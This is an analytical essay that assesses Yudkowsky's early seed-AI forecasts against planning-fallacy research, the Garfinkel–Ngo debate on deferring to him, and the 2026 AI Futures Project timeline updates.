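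Part of the reason is that a plan with many steps can easily run late even when each step is likely to finish on time. A new building opens on schedule only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but there may be a good chance that at least one of them happens. In January 2001 Yudkowsky listed four steps that would get the Institute's programming started, and he later divided the programming itself into three stages. If each of these seven had an 80% chance of finishing on schedule, and none affected the others, the chance that all seven would do so was 0.8⁷, or 21%. At 90% each, it was 48%.

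Planners often add something for delays. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was rarely enough, because people start from their original figure and don't move far from it.

Kahneman had seen the problem first-hand. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993; passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*) describes his experience with a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making in 1976. After about a year's work, Kahneman asked everyone at a meeting to write down how much longer they needed, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that he thought this team was slightly below average. Nobody disputed his figures, but the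 team ignored them and finished about eight years later.

The expert already knew the record but did not use it until Kahneman asked. His figures came from memory, and Kahneman conceded in McKinsey Quarterly that such an informal survey fell short of scientific standards. The figures were still far more accurate than the team's own guesses.

Better evidence comes from five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, in which Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked Canadian students when they would finish a piece of work and then checked when they did.

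| Work | Average prediction | Average time taken | Finished by the predicted time | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 30% | Not asked |
| School assignment | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 37% | 74% |
| Personal task, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 43% | 70% |
| School assignment, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 44% | 84% |

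The averages leave out work that students never finished, so the real delays were longer. Telling students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, which suggests the students weren't just trying to look good.

The thesis writers also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half had finished by then. But students who predicted longer times usually took longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. They could judge well whether their work would take longer than other people's, even though they were poor judges of how long it would take.

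When students thought aloud, 71% of their remarks were about their plans, 7% about past experience and 3% about problems that might arise. Asked about earlier work that had run late, they tended to blame temporary outside causes. In one experiment, Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience with the present task, and the students no longer underestimated how long they would take. In another, people predicting when somebody else would finish overestimated the time.

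*Backward planning* reviews later research that found the same underestimation in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work. Yudkowsky also came to accept the remedy. In his essay *Planning Fallacy*, he advises anyone whose project broadly resembles earlier ones to ask how long those took and ignore whatever seems special about their own. He warns that the answer will sound "hideously long" but will be true.

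### What the seed AI schedule left out

Yudkowsky's schedules had large gaps. The four steps of January 2001 had no dates, and the *Plan* left its last six years for the hardest work. Neither schedule allowed for discovering that the theory was wrong and starting again, as Goertzel's team had to do with Webmind in 1999. Yudkowsky also came to believe that making a seed AI safe was much harder than he had allowed for, and if he was right, the schedules left out a whole stage of research.

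He had heard the outside view from Hal Finney, but he attributed the old predictions to "wild optimism" and the field's failures to "physics envy". Both diagnoses may have been right, but each gave him a reason to think that earlier failures did not apply to him, just as the students' excuses had done for them.

The warning about allowances for delay also applies to the Institute's range, because Yudkowsky set that range by widening his original guess. Similarly, the thesis writers' worst-case dates were too early because people imagining a bad outcome still start from their plan.

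Unlike the students, who hardly thought about obstacles, he discussed many ways the project could fail or run late in the *Plan*. He was still too optimistic, perhaps because he had never run a comparable project and had no delays of his own to learn from.

Deadlines also work differently for research. In one of the studies, students expected to finish in 5.9 days, had a deadline 12.9 days away, and took 11.0 days. Their finishing times followed the deadline much more closely than the predictions. A deadline can have this effect on essays because students know how to write them. Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology gave him a deadline, but he did not know how to build a mind.

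### What an outside view would have said in 2000

Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing projects that have little in common by how far each overran its own forecast. The table applies this to the Institute's two most likely dates, counting from January 2001. The overrun for the Sydney Opera House comes from figures in Buehler and colleagues' paper. Planners in 1957 expected it to open early in 1963, but it opened in 1973. For the curriculum, the table uses the middle of the team's guesses, 24 months.

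| Comparison | Actual time ÷ predicted time | 2008 becomes | 2010 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours theses | 1.6 | 2012 | 2016 |
| School assignments | 1.8 | 2014 | 2018 |
| Sydney Opera House | 2.7 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Kahneman's curriculum | 4 | 2029 | 2037 |

These dates are generous to the Institute, because people already knew how to write theses and put up buildings. A closer comparison is with earlier attempts at general AI, none of which had succeeded. A simple rule for an event that has never happened is that after *t* years without success, the chance of success in the next *T* years is T/(t + T).

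AI research became a field in 1956, so *t* was 44 in 2000. The rule gives a 19% chance of success by 2010 (10/54), a 31% chance by 2020 (20/64) and an even chance by 2044. A 31% forecast for the end of 2020 has a Brier score of 0.10, much better than the 0.90 assigned above to the Institute's range. These are the chances of anybody succeeding, so the chance for one new organisation with no programmers was smaller.

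Kahneman and Tversky recommended starting from the average for the class and moving towards the inside estimate only as far as such estimates have proved reliable. If the class is centred on 2044 and the inside estimate is 2010, an inside estimate with no proven reliability leaves the forecast at 2044, and one that deserves half weight moves it to 2027. In 2000 nobody had successfully predicted the arrival of any kind of general AI, so it was hard to justify giving the inside estimate much weight.

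But they also recognised that some problems have no useful reference class, such as predicting when researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Forecasting seed AI is more like that problem than like forecasting when a school curriculum will be finished. An outside view in 2000 therefore could not have given a single date. All the versions above predict a later completion date than the Institute did, and the two most relevant leave a large chance that the project never finishes.

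### Garfinkel's case for deferring less

Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* after Yudkowsky had begun saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the risk this century in the low-to-middle single digits per cent. He used this history to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

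Garfinkel lists six examples and calls only two fairly clear-cut, the nanotechnology forecast and the Institute's dates for AI. Three others concern Yudkowsky's later arguments about AI, which people still dispute. The last is that Yudkowsky does not seem to have taken these errors into account. Garfinkel accepts that a full review would be more favorable to Yudkowsky, but he thinks it is fair to select bad examples when someone is already highly respected and often points to his own successes.

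A selection of failures can show that a record contains serious errors, but not how common they are. Suppose a forecaster makes independent predictions with 95% confidence and is perfectly calibrated. The chance of at least two misses is 9% in ten forecasts and 60% in forty. Two bad misses therefore suggest overconfidence if Yudkowsky made ten forecasts at that confidence, but are almost no evidence of it if he made forty, and nobody has counted how many he made.

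Garfinkel also leaves out the Institute's caveat, in the sentence after its dates, that they were "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought the whole passage read more like a 70% range than a 90% one, but a 70% range would still have had a poor Brier score of 0.72.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole method in a reply below the post. He considers Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. He argued that most other people have no comparable list of errors because they never made big claims, and that anyone who makes such claims in a new field will have "a mixed track record". In his view, the main reason to defer to such a thinker is to learn which ideas deserve attention. The exact probabilities matter less, and readers can correct for overconfidence.

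Garfinkel answered that Ngo had merged two questions, whether Yudkowsky is unusually original and whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. He did not dispute the originality, but said that people already took the risk from AI seriously and now needed to know whether it was nearer 5% or 99%.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave an example of why the probability matters. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000, so its value falls by a factor of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the value falls by less than half.

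Ngo replied with a calculation about funding research that is useful only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90% chance of being right and everyone else gives them 10%. A cautious funder could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight, and give everyone else's figure the remaining 70%. The funder's estimate would be 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%, so the funder would value the research about twice as highly as someone who ignores Yudkowsky. Ngo considered that a small difference for such decisions.

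Ngo is right that the early forecasts deserve credit for their ideas. In 1999 hardly anyone was asking what would happen when AI could improve AI, and by 2026 companies and governments were asking it. But his defence does little to excuse the dates. The forecast of 2008 gave readers no new idea to take up and correct, and people who trusted it needed it to be well calibrated when they decided whether to donate, join the project or plan for a pension.

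### His youth and his disavowal

Yudkowsky was 21 when the Institute published its estimate, and some of his defenders think holding the early forecasts against him is as unfair as quoting a school essay. Garfinkel still counts the nanotechnology forecast against him, partly because Yudkowsky had thought about the subject at length and built his career around it.

The forecast resembles his present view of AI, but a person can learn a great deal in twenty years. His youth at the time is a reason to expect better judgement from him later, but it does not change the forecast's score.

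On his website, Yudkowsky told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person". Elsewhere he set the cutoff at 2002, and only this later cutoff covers his January 2002 message repeating the range of 2005 to 2020. Neither covers the recruitment page, if it dates from 2003, or the "brain in a box in a basement", which he was still describing in 2011. His belief in a small team therefore outlasted the early dates and can't be explained by his having been a teenager.

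To judge whether Yudkowsky would make the same kind of mistake again, readers need to know what he thinks went wrong as well as which views he has disavowed. Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky's accounts of his early errors mainly explain why he took so long to worry about AI. The fault he finds in his old plan is that it underestimated how important and difficult it is to make an AI safe. Garfinkel found no similar account of what went wrong with the forecasts.

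In his 2021 dialogue on biological forecasts, Yudkowsky quoted his own 1999 estimate of 2020 for a seed AI and had a character mock it for lacking a probability distribution. He replied that almost nobody gave one in 1999, and that he had not yet read the research on biased judgement. He gave his younger self credit for being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed" instead of hiding behind a wide range. He then called the subject a digression that he might write about separately.

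He openly admits the error here and attributes it to bad thinking rather than bad luck. But the admission is short, and 2020 was the best of the dates he held at the time. The dialogue does not explain why he later moved to 2008, or why he expected his own project to save so many years. When he recounts widening the range, he describes how he made the estimate but not what was wrong with it.

Yudkowsky's practice has changed more than his explanations. He now considers naming specific years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and has avoided turning his intuitions about timing into probabilities in case the numbers are worse than the intuitions. This prevents another missed date like 2008, but it also means nobody can check whether his judgement of dates has improved.

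### Why one bad record proves little about a method

The outside view depends on the choice of comparison, so forecasters should not always trust it. Even a simple rule can give almost any answer. The rule that produced 2044 measured the field's progress in years, but a forecaster could just as reasonably measure it in calculations performed. If computing speed doubles every two years, the total number of calculations ever performed also doubles about every two years. The rule gives an even chance of success by the time the total has doubled, so a forecast made in 2000 would have given 2002 instead of 2044.

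Neither years nor calculations are obviously the right unit. Counting years leaves out the growth of computing, and counting calculations misses the work of deciding what to calculate. The amount of research might be a better measure, but then the date depends on how fast research was growing. If the total amount of research had been doubling every ten years, the same rule would have given 2010, the Institute's own date.

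The choice of which people to compare is just as open. Founders who thought they had found the way to general AI had a poor record in 2000. Today the same group includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who bet early on neural networks, and Dario Amodei, who expected larger language models to keep improving when many researchers thought they would stall. Yudkowsky has named both men as people who made bold, correct predictions. They too were forecasting from a detailed view of what would work, and no one could have picked them out beforehand using only the outside view of founders.

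Founders' forecasts, like those of AGI researchers, tend to be early even if founders reason no worse than other people, because someone who expected AI in 2060 had little reason to start a company or charity to build it in 2000. This alone is a reason to expect AI later than founders predict.

The errors also provide little evidence, because they overlap. Yudkowsky's early date, his few programmers and his modest computers all follow from one belief, that building seed AI would depend mostly on insight. If that belief was wrong, the three forecasts were likely to fail together. In statistics, if *n* measurements have an average correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as informative as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore only as informative as about 1.2 independent forecasts.

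The forecasts by Goertzel and Voss add some evidence, because they had their own designs and were also far too early. But they talked to the same people and shared the belief that a good design was the main thing missing, so even a long table of failed forecasts from this community contains only a few independent tests of forecasting from the inside.

### When the outside view was too slow

Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters are people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and they usually start from base rates. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress.

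Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. He predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

The worst miss was in mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

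Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests a limit to Kahneman and Tversky's advice, which is that a class average is a poor guide when the process that produced it is changing. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last or fall back towards the older average. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the two, the kind of compromise Kahneman and Tversky recommend, and these forecasts were wrong because the faster pace continued.

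Some forecasts from the period seriously underestimated progress, but others were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction was close to the result on several tests. Forecasters expected models to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and they scored 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on total employment or economic output, as Todd acknowledges.

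Todd found that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Expecting what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen would have worked well. Their projects therefore took up to three times as long as they said, much like the theses and the opera house. But their inside view was still more accurate than the superforecasters' outside view. Similarly, people in the student experiments overestimated how long others would take.

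The company leaders were predicting the next version of systems that already worked, and they could see results that outsiders could not. A team that has built several models knows roughly how long the next one takes. The Institute had not built any by 2001, so its inside view was based only on a plan.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

A new set of short-timeline forecasts allows a direct comparison with the Singularity Institute's. They come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced on 10 November that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's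 best human research team without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

These dates are even closer than the Institute's were, and they concern much the same event, but the two groups of forecasters differed in what they could measure. The more recent group's most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. From it they calculated that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. (The figure of 1.6 given earlier compares the present pace with what it would be now without AI.) They then projected several measures forward.

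| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

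In 2001 Yudkowsky could graph the speed of computers, but nobody could graph AI's work on AI research, because no AI did any. Later forecasts had more data, so they depend much less on single judgements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered one requirement for automated programming, from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one year, because a new model had impressed him. He estimates that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, so this change brings the date forward by about six months. By comparison, Yudkowsky's revised estimate of the brain's computing power made a difference of fifteen to twenty years.

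The AI Futures Project also defines its milestones, gives probabilities and explains its changes of mind in public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario appeared, and other members expected it later still. They kept 2027 in the story because it remained his most likely year. The Institute also published its most likely years, but no median to show how much later it thought the AI might come. The project's forecasters are also not building the AI themselves, so they have no work of their own to be optimistic about.

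Better evidence has not made the model built by Lifland and colleagues reliable. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues say that the model was wrong and that they have not yet worked out why. They published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they warn that the new calculations may contain errors. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, criticizes the earlier models and suggests that a compelling story and seemingly rigorous research may explain why people took the AI 2027 scenario so seriously.

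The agreement between the methods in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use either Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind that estimate from the public. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates would move later together, just as Yudkowsky's forecasts failed together.

All the methods also assume that trends will continue into a stage that nobody has observed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted in August that they did not know what length of task an AI must handle before it can replace human programmers, or whether any length would be enough. They turned to company revenue and measures of how much AI speeds up programmers. These are more relevant, but an AI that makes researchers much faster may still lack something that only the researchers supply.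 Yudkowsky had a larger version of this problem when he tried to estimate how capable a crude mind must be before it could improve itself, with no working example to measure. The forecasters of 2026 have several examples, and the date they chose is only a year away.
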